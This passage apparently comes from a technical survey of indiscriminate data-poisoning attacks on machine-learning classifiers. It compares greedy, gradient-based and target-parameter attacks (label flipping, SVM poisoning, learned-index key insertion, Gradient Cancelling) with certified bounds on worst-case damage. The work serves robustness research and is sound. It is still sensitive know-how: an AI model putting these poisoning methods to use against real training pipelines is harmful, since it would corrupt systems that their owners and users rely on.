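The attacker computes this gain for every available example, using the best new label for each, and flips the labels with the largest positive gains. Because the gains add up, no other choice within the budget can do better at that step. If the gains are 9, 7, 4 and 1 and the attacker may flip two labels, the best total is 16. The attacker doesn't need to retrain anything. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi note that earlier label-flipping methods trained more classifiers as the budget and the number of classes grew.

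The proof covers each step but not the whole training run. A weaker step now might leave the model more vulnerable to later flips, and the greedy attacker would miss it.

In the 2025 version of the paper, flipping 5% of the labels in ten-class experiments lowered test accuracy by 10–19%, averaged over six runs. That version ranked examples by the score of their best new label, whereas the current version ranks them by the improvement over the original label. A new label with a good score offers little improvement if the original was almost as good, so the older rule wasn't always optimal even for one step. The damage it caused is still a valid lower bound on the network's vulnerability under the same threat model.

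El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that the attack did more damage than random flipping under similar budgets. This shows that the choice of labels matters, but random flipping is too weak a comparison to show how close the attack comes to the best one. At the same overall budget, an attacker with access to more of the data could do more damage than one who can flip a larger share of a small portion, probably because a larger pool contains more labels with high gains.

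The attacker in these experiments can choose new flips after seeing how the model has changed, and the old flips don't carry over to the next round. An attacker who must choose all the poison before training starts can't do this, so the accuracy that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi measured isn't necessarily an upper bound on A* for a fixed poisoned dataset.

### Greedy attackers and attackers who know the future

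Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, measured what a greedy attacker loses by looking only one step ahead. In their set-up, a fixed model called the teacher supplies correct labels for a stream of data, and a student with the same architecture learns from each batch once. The attacker wants the student to imitate a third model, the target. At each step the attacker chooses a number a and gives the student the labels

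$$y^{\dagger} = (1-a)\,y^{\text{teacher}} + a\,y^{\text{target}}.$$

The labels are clean when a = 0 and are the target's when a = 1. The attacker tries to minimize the sum of two penalties over the whole stream. The first is proportional to a² and multiplied by a constant C, and the second is for the distance between the student's predictions and the target's.

Margiotta and colleagues compared four attackers. One kept a fixed, one chose a greedily, one learned a policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and a "clairvoyant" one knew all future data and optimised the full sequence of actions. No realistic attacker can do better than a perfectly optimised clairvoyant one, so the best realistic attack performs between the greedy and clairvoyant attacks.

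One poisoned batch barely moves the student, but the shift persists for many steps. A greedy attacker who compared the full penalty for an action with its benefit at the next step alone would therefore attack too weakly. Margiotta and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the next step's benefit by a weight, which the attacker tunes by simulating training on past data. In their linear model, the right weight is about 50, roughly the number of steps over which an earlier shift fades.

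With this weight, the greedy attacker's actions were close to the clairvoyant attacker's on the same data, even with one example per batch. The student followed almost the same path under both attacks, and the greedy attack did only slightly worse on the attacker's objective, on average. Greedy actions tended to be somewhat larger, because the greedy attacker can't save effort for a more useful moment. For the linear student, the clairvoyant problem is convex, so an optimiser can find its true minimum, which makes this a strong comparison.

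Margiotta and colleagues prove that the greedy attack is optimal in the long run for linear students when batches are extremely large. They have only numerical evidence for small batches. They also tested a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, where the greedy attack beat the constant one. They couldn't compute the clairvoyant attack on that network because the optimisation was too far from convex, so the greedy attack's distance from the optimum is unknown. That distance is also unknown in their experiments on real images, which used only greedy attacks and, for the larger networks, trained only the last layer.

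A small shortfall in the attacker's objective can also make a large difference to accuracy. If the target and teacher give opposite labels to every input, a linear student that has moved 49.5% of the way from teacher to target still classifies everything correctly, while one that has moved 50.5% gets everything wrong. Near this threshold, an attack could come within 2% of the best possible shift and still leave accuracy at 100%, when the best attack would reduce it to zero.

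*Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) reports that a greedy rule, taken from research on choosing examples to teach a model quickly, performed poorly compared with an attack that plans several steps ahead. The attacker in this paper altered inputs, whereas the attacker in Margiotta and colleagues' study altered labels and had a tuned weight on the future. These differences may explain the less favourable result for greedy methods, and they are a reason not to expect greedy attacks to be near-optimal in general.

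### Regression on the ranks of database keys

Some databases use a learned index, a model that predicts where a record is in a sorted list from its key. In the simplest case, the model is a straight line fitted to the keys and their ranks. An attacker who inserts a key raises the rank of every larger key by one, which can make the relationship between keys and ranks less linear. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020) introduced a greedy attack that repeatedly inserts the key that raises the error most. In its experiments, trying every possible set of keys never gave a better result.

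*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) proves that this attack is optimal for one inserted key. As a poison key moves between two existing keys, the mean squared error of the fitted line can rise, fall, or fall and then rise, so it is always highest next to an existing key. The attacker can check all such positions quickly.

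For two keys, the greedy attack can fail. Sato and colleagues give an example with the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, for which the errors are:

| Inserted keys | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.128 |
| 12 | 0.2984 |
| 37 | 0.2977 |
| 12 and 10 (greedy) | 0.560 |
| 37 and 38 (best) | 0.602 |

The greedy attacker chooses 12 because it is very slightly better than 37, and ends with 93% of the greatest possible error. Returns also increase here instead of diminishing. Inserting 37 raises the error by 0.170, and then inserting 38 raises it by another 0.304. So the coverage argument doesn't apply, and the 1 − 1/e guarantee can't explain why the greedy attack does well in this problem.

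Sato and colleagues instead compute an upper bound, for each dataset, on the error that any permitted attack can cause. They let the attacker insert the same key several times and duplicate existing keys, which can only increase the maximum error. They also let the attacker choose the poison after seeing the slope of the line. For a fixed slope, the attacker does the most damage either by placing all the poison on one existing key or by dividing it between the smallest and largest keys, so there are few cases to check. The upper bound is the smallest value of this worst-case error over all slopes. Computing it is faster than running the greedy attack.

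Across 3,000 cases with 1,000 keys each, from three synthetic and three real sources, the bound averaged 1.03 times the greedy attack's error and never exceeded 1.25 times. The greedy attack therefore achieved at least 80% of the optimum in every case. When Sato and colleagues varied the number of keys, the share of the optimum guaranteed by the bound fell as low as 64% in one case, but the averages stayed above 91%.

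Part of this gap exists because the bound is loose. Sato and colleagues could compute the exact optimum for datasets of 50 keys with up to five insertions, and the greedy attack always reached at least 93.3% of it. But on larger datasets, some of the gap exists because the greedy attack is suboptimal. An attack that places poison in at most three blocks, one at each end of the key range and one in between, sometimes caused about 16% more error than the greedy attack and never caused less.

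In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026), Sato, Aumüller and Matsui extended their earlier work to a more complex index, which covers the keys with a series of line segments and starts a new one whenever the error would exceed a set limit. The attacker tries to force the index to use as many segments as possible. The attack works from left to right, choosing the poison keys for one segment at a time. It applies a penalty for each poison key, because a key used now can't shorten a later segment. Like the tuned weight in the study by Margiotta and colleagues, this penalty adjusts a short-sighted choice to take some account of later steps.

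Adding poison equal to 10% of the keys increased the number of segments by up to 120 times. The computed upper bound was at most 1.92 times what the attack achieved, so the attack reached at least 52% of the optimum. The gap could exist because a better attack would cause more damage, because the bound is higher than the true optimum, or both.

### Why the guarantees don't extend to deep networks

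The 1 − 1/e guarantee requires that poison points have diminishing returns and that the attacker finds the best single point at every step. Neither condition holds for an ordinary deep network. A poison image changes parameters that affect the predictions for every other image, so two poison images can reinforce each other, as the keys 37 and 38 do. An attacker also can't search every possible image for the best one.

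The one-step result for label flipping extends further than the others, but this doesn't help much. At fixed parameters, the average gradient of most networks is also a sum with one term per example, so choosing the flips with the largest gains would again be optimal for that step. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested their rule on a small neural network but gave no proof. A proof would still cover only a single update, whereas accuracy under attack depends on the model after thousands. A sequence of optimal steps can end badly for the attacker, just as the best first key led to a suboptimal pair.

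The other two studies depend on properties of linear models. Margiotta and colleagues could compare greedy and clairvoyant attacks on linear models because the clairvoyant problem was solvable, but it was not solvable for their small neural network. Sato and colleagues rely on an exact formula for the error of a fitted line and on the fact that keys have a single order. They leave neural networks to future work.

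A greedy attack on a deep network might come close to the worst case, but nobody can tell from the attack alone, because there is no general guarantee and no computed optimum to compare it with. Many attacks on image classifiers adjust all the poison images together. This lets them exploit combinations that a greedy attacker would miss, but joint optimisation can also stop at a local optimum.

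## Experiments on linear models

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a class from the sign of the total. Training usually minimises a convex loss, often with a penalty on large weights that leaves only one minimum. Each poison set then leads to one model, whatever the random seed, and retraining is quick. The attacker can calculate how a small change in a poison point will change the trained model. For some linear classifiers, researchers have computed approximate limits on what the best attack could do.

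### The derivative of a trained model

At the minimum of a smooth training loss, the gradient is zero. Write x for one poison point, g(x, θ) for the training loss on the clean data plus x, and θ(x) for the parameters that training finds. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, g\big(x, \theta(x)\big) = 0.$$

This equation holds wherever the attacker puts x. If x moves slightly, the gradient changes for two reasons: the poison point pulls on the parameters differently, and the parameters themselves move. The two changes must cancel, so

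$$C + H\,\frac{d\theta}{dx} = 0, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \frac{d\theta}{dx} = -H^{-1}C.$$

Here C is the cross-derivative, which gives the change in the gradient when x moves and θ stays fixed. H is the Hessian, which gives the change when θ moves and x stays fixed. The attacker wants to raise the test loss f(θ), and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{df}{dx} = -(\nabla_\theta f)^{\top} H^{-1} C.$$

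This is the formula from Mehra and Hamm without its first term, because the poison point affects the test loss only through the trained parameters.

In the earlier example, a model predicts the mean θ of ten training values, one of which is the poison value x. The training loss is half the sum of squared distances from θ to the ten values, so H = 10 and C = −1. Increasing x by one unit therefore increases θ by 0.1. If x is 1 and the clean values average zero, θ is 0.1. The correct prediction is zero, so the squared error has a slope of 0.2 in θ and a slope of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 in x. The attacker can tell from this positive slope that increasing x increases the error, without retraining the model on a different value.

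The formula saves much more computation for images. An attacker would need 784 additional training runs to find the effect of each pixel of a 784-pixel poison image by trial. The formula gives all 784 slopes after one run. But Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) note in *The Hammer and the Nut* that the time needed to invert H grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The cube is about 5 × 10⁸ for 784 weights, which a computer can handle in seconds at most, but it is 10²¹ for ten million parameters. Researchers had poisoned several linear methods, including logistic and ridge regression, before *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced an approximation that could be used on small deep networks.

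### One poison point against a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) applied the same idea to the support vector machine (SVM) in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. An SVM separates two classes, +1 and −1, by the sign of a score. Its hinge loss for an example is zero if the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to the shortfall.

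The hinge loss has a kink, so the formula with the Hessian doesn't apply directly to the SVM. The trained SVM is a weighted combination of training points. Points beyond the margin on the correct side have zero weight, points that violate the margin have the maximum weight, and points exactly on the margin have weights in between. The scores of the points on the margin must stay at exactly +1 or −1 when the poison moves, which gives a small system of linear equations for the change in the SVM.

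To attack a classifier of ones and sevens, the attacker copies an image of a seven and gives it the label "one". One step of the attack then works as follows:

1. Retrain the SVM with the current poison image.
2. Find the validation images with a positive hinge loss, and calculate how their total loss would change with each pixel of the poison.
3. Move the poison image a short, fixed distance in the direction that increases this loss fastest.

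The attacker repeats these steps until the loss stops rising noticeably. Each move has to be short because the calculation is valid only while no training point joins or leaves the margin. If the poison point moves so far onto the correct side that its weight becomes zero, moving it slightly no longer affects the SVM, and the attack stops.

In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show, one poison image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% on three pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images per pair. The starting image was a mislabelled example, so the error at the first step shows the effect of a single random label flip. Optimising the pixels caused far more damage than the flip alone. The final image of a seven had a straighter lower part, which made it look more like a one.

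The effect was much smaller on a larger training set. A later experiment, described below, added about 390 poison images to the full set of 13,007 training images of ones and sevens. The best of four attacks raised an SVM's error by only 2.4 percentage points.

The attack finds a local maximum, and there is usually no way to tell how close it is to the global maximum. In one artificial example with two features, Biggio and colleagues trained an SVM for every position of the poison point within a box and mapped the resulting errors. For an SVM with a curved boundary, the attack ended at the position with the highest classification error on the map. Such a map is impossible with 784 features. When adding several poison points, they optimised them one at a time, and they list optimising them together as future work.

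### An upper bound and an attack from one procedure

Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to calculate both an upper limit on the damage and an attack that often comes close to it. Before training an SVM, their defender discards points far from the centre of their class. A second filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres. F is the set of points that pass both filters. In the main experiments the defender knows the true centres, so the attacker can't change F and gains nothing from poison outside it.

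The calculation relies on two assumptions. The first is that a model's average loss on the clean training data is close to its average loss on test data, which is reasonable for a large dataset and a penalty on large weights. The second is that the filters remove no clean points that matter much to the model, so the clean data can be treated as if all of it were kept. Steinhardt and colleagues also add the loss on the poison to the loss on the clean data. This is always safe for an upper bound, because hinge loss is never negative. The problem is then to bound

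$$M = \max_{P \subseteq F}\; \min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n} L(\theta;\, D \cup P),$$

where L is the total loss over a set of examples and P contains εn points.

Any fixed model θ gives an upper bound on M. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on D and P, so its total loss can't exceed that of θ. The loss of θ on the poison, in turn, can't exceed εn times its loss at the worst point in F. Therefore

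$$M \;\le\; U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}L(\theta;\, D) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta;\, x, y).$$

If some model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 at any permitted point, then adding 30% poison can't raise M above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. This bound holds whatever poison the attacker chooses, and the only search it requires is for the permitted point with the highest loss. For an SVM with these filters, that search is a convex problem that can be solved exactly.

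The remaining task is to find a θ with a low U(θ). The procedure starts from an arbitrary model and finds the permitted point with the highest loss. It then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and that point, and repeats both steps until it has found εn points. The lowest U(θ) found during the procedure is the upper bound, and the collected points are the candidate attack.

The upper bound and the candidate attack's loss are close because the process that lowers the bound also produces the poison points. Online learning theory, which studies learners that update after each example, limits how much worse the sequence of models can do on average than the best fixed model. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the bound and the attack's loss is no larger than this average shortfall. If the loss is convex, the shortfall shrinks towards zero as the number of poison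 points grows. Adding 30% to the MNIST ones and sevens means about 3,900 poison points.

The results differ sharply between images and text:

- On MNIST ones and sevens, the candidate attack reached the upper bound on the training loss, which stayed below 0.1 even with 30% poison. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound on the average loss is also a bound on the error rate. This gives the 7% limit mentioned earlier.
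- On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, attack and bound met in the same way. The certified error was at most 10%.
- On the Enron collection of spam and ordinary emails, there was a wide gap between the attack and the bound.
- On IMDB film reviews, the gap was also wide, but 3% poison was enough to raise the test error from 12% to 23%.

On the image datasets, the attacks come close to the bound in loss but not in error. No attack tried on either dataset produced more than 4% error, which is at least three percentage points below the bound on MNIST and at least six below it on Dogfish. These attacks were also allowed to use invalid pixel values, so an attacker limited to valid ones might do less damage.

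For text, each feature counts a word, so a real poison document needs whole numbers, and finding the best ones takes a lot of computation. An approximate solver handled Enron's 5,166 words, while IMDB's 89,527 words required random rounding. The upper bound allows fractions, which makes it looser. The gap between the bound and the attack may therefore come from a loose bound, a weak attack or both. Even so, the IMDB attack shows that the classifier is vulnerable. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which allow more kinds of poison without making the two classes easier to separate.

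They also tried a gradient attack like that of Biggio and colleagues and an attack that inserted copies of clean images with the wrong label. On the image data, both did much less damage than the candidate attack. The gradient attack seemed to get stuck in local optima.

The gap is no longer guaranteed to be small when the defender estimates the centres from poisoned data, because the poison then changes which points pass the filters. With 30% poison, the test error on Dogfish rose from 1% to 22%. With 5% poison or less, the calculated loss on MNIST stayed at or below 0.12, so the dataset still looked safe.

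The argument also fails for neural networks because it assumes that training finds a model with the lowest possible total loss. A network's training may end at a poor local minimum, and poison might make this more likely.

### Steering training towards a chosen classifier

In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020), the attacker first picks a bad classifier as the target, then adds poisoned data until training produces a model close to it.

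At each step, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison points added so far. The attacker then adds the point for which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most. Because the target model fits this point better than the current model does, training on it makes the next model behave more like the target.

The largest difference in loss over all possible points also serves as a measure of distance. If the current model's loss is nowhere more than 0.1 above the target's, it is 0.1-close to the target. Suya and colleagues prove that after T poison points the attack has produced a model whose distance from the target is at most

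$$\frac{K + \alpha(T)}{\gamma\, T}.$$

Here K measures how much worse the target fits the clean data than the clean model does, and γ is a constant for the given target and task. The term α(T) grows only logarithmically in T, so the distance goes to zero. The proof requires a convex loss, a suitable penalty on the parameters and a target that some training set could produce. It also requires the attacker to find the point with the largest loss difference. This is possible for an SVM, but for logistic regression the attacker has to use an approximate search.

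A similar comparison shows how many points any attack would need. Suppose the target's total loss on the clean data is 600 higher than that of some other model θ. Training will prefer θ unless the poison makes up the difference. If no permitted point has a loss under θ that exceeds its loss under the target by more than 3, this takes at least 200 points. In general, leaving out the penalty on large weights,

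$$|P| \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_{\text{target}};\, D) - L(\theta;\, D)}{\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta;\, x,y) - \ell(\theta_{\text{target}};\, x,y)\big]}.$$

Every θ gives a valid lower bound, so Suya and colleagues calculate the bound with each model from an attack and keep the highest value. This bound is for the model that the poison actually produced, which differs slightly from the original target.

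For SVMs that predict whether a person has a high income, using the Adult census data, they aimed to make the classifier misclassify one group of people. The lower bounds were 86–89% of the number of points used, so no attack could have reached the same models with many fewer. When the goal was to lower general accuracy, the gaps were wider:

| Dataset | Target's intended error | Points used | Minimum needed | Accuracy reached |
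|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 5% | 1,737 | 874 | 94.6% |
| MNIST 1–7 | 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 | 90.2% |
| MNIST 1–7 | 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 | 85.9% |
| Dogfish | 10% | 32 | 15 | 89.8% |
| Dogfish | 20% | 89 | 45 | 82.0% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 169 | 83 | 71.7% |

On Dogfish, another attack might need only half as many points to produce the same model. Suya and colleagues suspect that their attack is inefficient there, because the calculated bound peaks partway through the run. This is weak evidence, since they calculated the bound only for models that the attack produced, and another model might have given a higher value.

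Even an attack that reached its target with the fewest possible points might not be the most harmful attack for its budget, because the worst-case accuracy depends on all the models that the attacker could produce with that budget, and the target is only one of them. Suya and colleagues chose targets with an existing heuristic and didn't search for the best one. They took training points that the clean model fitted badly, flipped their labels, added several copies to the training data and used the model trained on the result as the target.

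Their MNIST results show how much the choice of target matters. The attack aimed at 15% error had lowered accuracy only to 97.3% with about 3,700 poison points, while the attack aimed at 10% error had already lowered it to 90.9% with about 3,300. For an attacker limited to about that many points, the 15% target was the worse choice, even though it eventually led to more damage. An attack that ends closer to its target also doesn't always do more damage. At 6,192 points, an older method named the KKT attack, which generally ended farther from its targets, lowered accuracy to 82.7%, compared with 85.9% for the new attack.

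On logistic regression, the older KKT attack performed far worse than the new one. With 181 poison points on Dogfish, the new attack lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 72.5%, while accuracy after the KKT attack was 99.5%. Suya and colleagues explain that the KKT attack's objective is highly non-convex for logistic regression and therefore hard to optimise. So even when the training problem is convex, a published attack may fall far short of the worst case.

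### A cheap heuristic without retraining

Cinà and colleagues asked whether attackers need to solve a bilevel problem to poison a linear classifier. In their attack, the attacker picks a class, places poison points where examples of that class are densest, and gives them another class's label. These labels conflict with those of the clean data nearby, so no straight boundary can fit both. The attacker needs a sample of similar data, but does not need the training set or have to train the victim's model.

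To save more time, the attacker builds each poison image as a weighted sum of a few real images from the chosen class and adjusts only the weights. About 15 weights were enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, compared with 784 and 3,072 values when adjusting every pixel.

Cinà and colleagues compared this heuristic with gradient attacks on the bilevel problem, including Biggio and colleagues' attack on SVMs. They used pairs of classes with 300 or 400 training images, and the poison made up as much as 20% of the training set. Accuracy was similar under both kinds of attack, though it was sometimes lower under the heuristic when the classifier only weakly penalized large weights.

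The heuristic was much faster than the gradient attack. It produced 100 poison images against an SVM for fours and zeros in 11 seconds, while the gradient attack took 123 seconds. Against logistic regression on CIFAR-10 frogs and ships, the heuristic produced 75 images in about 9 seconds, while the gradient attack took 16,851 seconds, or 4.7 hours.

The bilevel attacks, which Cinà and colleagues describe as exact, follow a gradient to a local optimum, which may not be the global one. If these attacks had found the poison with the highest possible validation loss, the heuristic could have beaten them only because validation loss and test accuracy are different measures. The heuristic's success suggests that the gradient attacks sometimes missed this poison. The heuristic isn't optimal either, since in a two-dimensional example in the same paper, the best position for one poison point is far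 from the dense region where the heuristic places it. Two attacks that lead to similar accuracy may therefore both be well short of the worst case.

### Data that resists poisoning

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues investigated why the same attacks ruin some linear classifiers and barely affect others. They ran four leading attacks, including those of Steinhardt and colleagues and of Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, on undefended classifiers with 3% poison. The four attacks usually did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

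To explain this, Suya and colleagues first solved a very simple case exactly. Each input is a single number, and the two classes follow bell curves with equal spread. The classifier predicts one class above a threshold and the other below it, and the attacker may place poisoned points anywhere between −u and u. They proved that an optimal attack needs points only at −u and u, each labeled as the class at the opposite end.

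If the budget and u are large enough, the best attack in this case reverses the classifier, so that it predicts the upper class below the threshold and the lower class above it. Otherwise the attack can only shift the threshold. When the centres of the classes are four standard deviations apart, the clean error is 2.3%, and a reversal raises it to 97.7%. Greater separation makes a reversal harder to achieve but more damaging.

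For data with many features, they derive an upper bound with the same reasoning as Steinhardt and colleagues, taking the clean model as the fixed θ. The error under the best attack is at most the clean model's average loss plus ε times its largest loss on any permitted poison point. The first term is small when the classes are far apart and have little spread, and the second is small when the threat model excludes extreme points.

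This suggests three measurements, all based on the clean classifier's scores. Separability is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, spread is the standard deviation of scores within the classes, and size is the range of scores that permitted poison could have. For SVMs, the results were:

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error | Separability ÷ spread | Separability ÷ size |
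|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The datasets with the highest ratios lost the least accuracy. Clean error predicts this loss poorly. Adult has by far the highest clean error, but its error barely rises under poisoning. Filtered Enron, which leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the boundary, has almost no clean error but loses a third of its accuracy. Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios only for test examples that the clean model classified correctly. This choice matters for Adult, because ratios from the whole test set tracked the error after poisoning instead of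 the increase in error.

Two further experiments each altered a single dataset. Filtering outliers from Enron raised the ratio of separability to size from 0.01 to 0.11, and the increase in error fell from 31.9 to 25.6 points. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from neural networks at different stages of training. Better features gave higher ratios and smaller increases in error, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error. The kinds of classifier and attack stayed the same throughout, which makes it more plausible that the properties of the data cause the difference. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, and their measurements can't predict how much damage the best attack would do.

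A small loss of accuracy can therefore mean either that the data are hard to poison or that the attack was poor. On Dogfish with logistic regression, the KKT attack was too weak. On MNIST ones and sevens with filters based on the true centres, the 7% bound rules out a devastating attack if its two assumptions hold. The evidence for the undefended SVMs is less conclusive. Four attacks did similarly little damage on MNIST ones and sevens, which may be because the classes are well separated, but a stronger attack could still exist.

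## Experiments on neural image classifiers

The calculations for linear classifiers depend on a training loss with a single minimum, which neural networks lack. To predict how a poison image will affect the trained network, an attacker has to trace its effect through the training run or find a way to avoid that step.

Researchers have tried both, and the measured damage has grown.

### Running training in reverse

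*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) avoided the implicit derivative, which requires the inverse of the Hessian. Its attacker trains the network for a limited number of steps and then applies the chain rule to those steps from the last to the first. This requires the network's parameters at every step. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the attacker recomputes them by running gradient descent backwards from the final parameters.

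The backward run is only approximate. Suppose the loss is θ²/2, so the gradient is θ, and the step size is 0.1. One training step from θ = 1 leads to 0.9. To undo it, the attacker adds a tenth of the gradient at 0.9 and gets 0.99 instead of 1. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* points out that even plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network after each small batch of examples, isn't reversible. Training methods that are reversible in theory run into rounding errors in practice.

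### Total Gradient Descent Ascent

In 2022, Lu, Kamath and Yu attacked larger networks with Total Gradient Descent Ascent. They treat poisoning as a game in which the victim and the attacker take turns. The victim takes ordinary training steps on the clean data and the poison. The attacker then changes the poison to raise the loss on validation data, using a formula from Mehra and Hamm that accounts for how the victim responds to the poison. The formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, which can be approximated by multiplying vectors by the Hessian without writing out the whole matrix. The attacker can adjust thousands of poison images together, whereas older methods produced them one at a time.

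The attacker doesn't wait for a full training run before each move, which saves a lot of time. But the formula assumes that the victim has finished training. Poison that raises the loss during the game may therefore do less harm to a network that trains on it from the beginning.

Adding 3% poison to the training data lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points. The same percentage lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network (one that scans images with small filters) on MNIST by only 1.11 points, which is less than the poison's share of the data.

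### Poison for a chosen set of parameters

These small losses could mean that neural networks resist poison or that the search for poison was poor. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), Lu, Kamath and Yu compared their earlier attack with one that overwrites the network's parameters directly instead of poisoning the training data. On the MNIST network, the poison had shifted the parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Overwriting them with a shift of at most 50% lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. So some very damaging parameters are at least as close to the clean ones as the poisoned parameters were. It remained unclear whether any poison could lead training to them.

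Their new attack, Gradient Cancelling, starts from such parameters:

1. Overwrite the clean network's parameters until it does badly on validation data. The result is the target.
2. Compute the average gradient of the training loss on the clean data at the target. This gradient is usually far from zero, so training on clean data alone would move away from the target.
3. Adjust the poison images until their gradient at the target cancels the clean gradient.
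4. Train a new network from scratch on the clean data and the poison.

Write g for the average gradient of the clean data at the target and p for the average gradient of the poison. With a poisoning ratio ε, the attacker minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert g + \varepsilon p \rVert^2.$$

Lu and colleagues tested a refinement of the KKT attack, which had done badly on logistic regression in tests by Suya and colleagues. The attacker chooses target parameters for the network, then searches for poison that brings the gradient of the training loss at the target to zero. If the gradient reaches zero, a training run that arrives at the target will stay there. Let g be the average gradient on the clean data at the target, and p the average gradient on the poison. With 3% as many poison points as clean ones, p must point in the opposite direction to g and be 33 times as large. Because the target stays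 fixed, the attacker computes g only once and doesn't retrain the network during the search. Lu and colleagues started the search from random clean images and changed only the pixels, not the labels.

They ran both attacks on the same networks with the same budgets. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with poison as a ratio of the clean data:

| Network and data | Clean accuracy | Total Gradient Descent Ascent, 3% | Same, 100% | Gradient Cancelling, 3% | Same, 100% | Target itself |
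|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 4.76 | 9.55 | 23.80 | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 17.21 | 13.73 | 18.33 | 21.69 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 14.33 | 13.22 | 20.15 | 24.77 |

With 3% poison, Gradient Cancelling did 2.5 to 8.6 times as much damage as the older attack. The small losses reported in 2022 were therefore largely due to a poor search.

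Some of the new damage in the main MNIST experiments came from poison images with pixel values outside the range of a real picture. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the accuracy lost to 3% poison fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network and from 6.10 to 3.25 for a fully connected one. A likely reason is that the gradient for the first layer's weights is proportional to the pixel values, so a few images with extreme pixels can cancel the gradients of many normal ones.

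### The smallest budget that can reach a target

Lu and colleagues also calculated how much poison a given target requires. The argument is simplest for logistic regression with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Write w for the target's weights, x for an example's features and y for its label. The score t = y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the target classifies the example correctly, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−t)). The gradient with respect to the weights is −yx/(1 + e^t), and its inner product with w is

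$$\langle w, \nabla_w \ell\rangle = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

The expression now depends on the features only through the score t. It grows without bound as t becomes more negative, but it has a minimum of about −0.278 at t ≈ 1.28. No poison point can contribute less than that, however extreme its features.

Let c be the inner product of w with the average clean gradient. With n clean examples and εn poison points, the total gradient can be zero only if the poison contributes −nc. It can contribute no less than −0.278εn, so

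$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{c}{0.278}.$$

If c is zero or negative, the threshold τ is zero. If c is positive, the clean data would shrink the target's weights during training. The poison has to counteract this shrinkage, but a point that the target already classifies with high confidence has almost no gradient, which limits its effect on the weights. Squared loss has no such limit. For least-squares regression with unrestricted data, Lu and colleagues show that any positive amount of poison can reach any target.

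If c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.02/0.278, or 7.2%. An attacker who adds 3% poison can offset at most 0.03 × 0.278 = 0.0083, less than half of the 0.02 needed, so no choice of poison images can make this target a minimum of the training loss.

But another target that makes exactly the same predictions may be within reach. For example, a target has c ≈ 0.02 if it misclassifies 5% of the clean examples with a score of −2 and classifies the rest correctly with a score of 4. Halving all the weights changes the scores to −1 and 2, and every prediction stays the same. The inner product becomes

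$$0.05 \times 0.731 - 0.95 \times 0.238 \approx -0.19,$$

so the threshold falls from about 7% to zero. If the features can be as extreme as necessary, any positive budget can then reach the target.

Lu and colleagues tested this on ten-class logistic regression for MNIST. Halving the target's weights lowered its estimated threshold from 115% to 54%. With 3% poison, the accuracy loss rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points, so an attacker who tried only the original target would have missed almost half of the damage.

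A high threshold for one target doesn't give a lower limit on the worst-case accuracy A*. Such a limit would require showing that an attacker can't reach any sufficiently damaging set of parameters, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may not be computationally feasible.

The threshold is also less informative for neural networks. Lu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the last layer. The resulting condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the gradients of the earlier layers must vanish too. With ten classes, one poison point can contribute as little as −1.10, compared with −0.278 for two classes, so the strict threshold is about four times lower. They report the two-class threshold for their experiments because it predicted the results better. For the ResNet-18 target, the two-class threshold is 129% and the strict one is about 33%.

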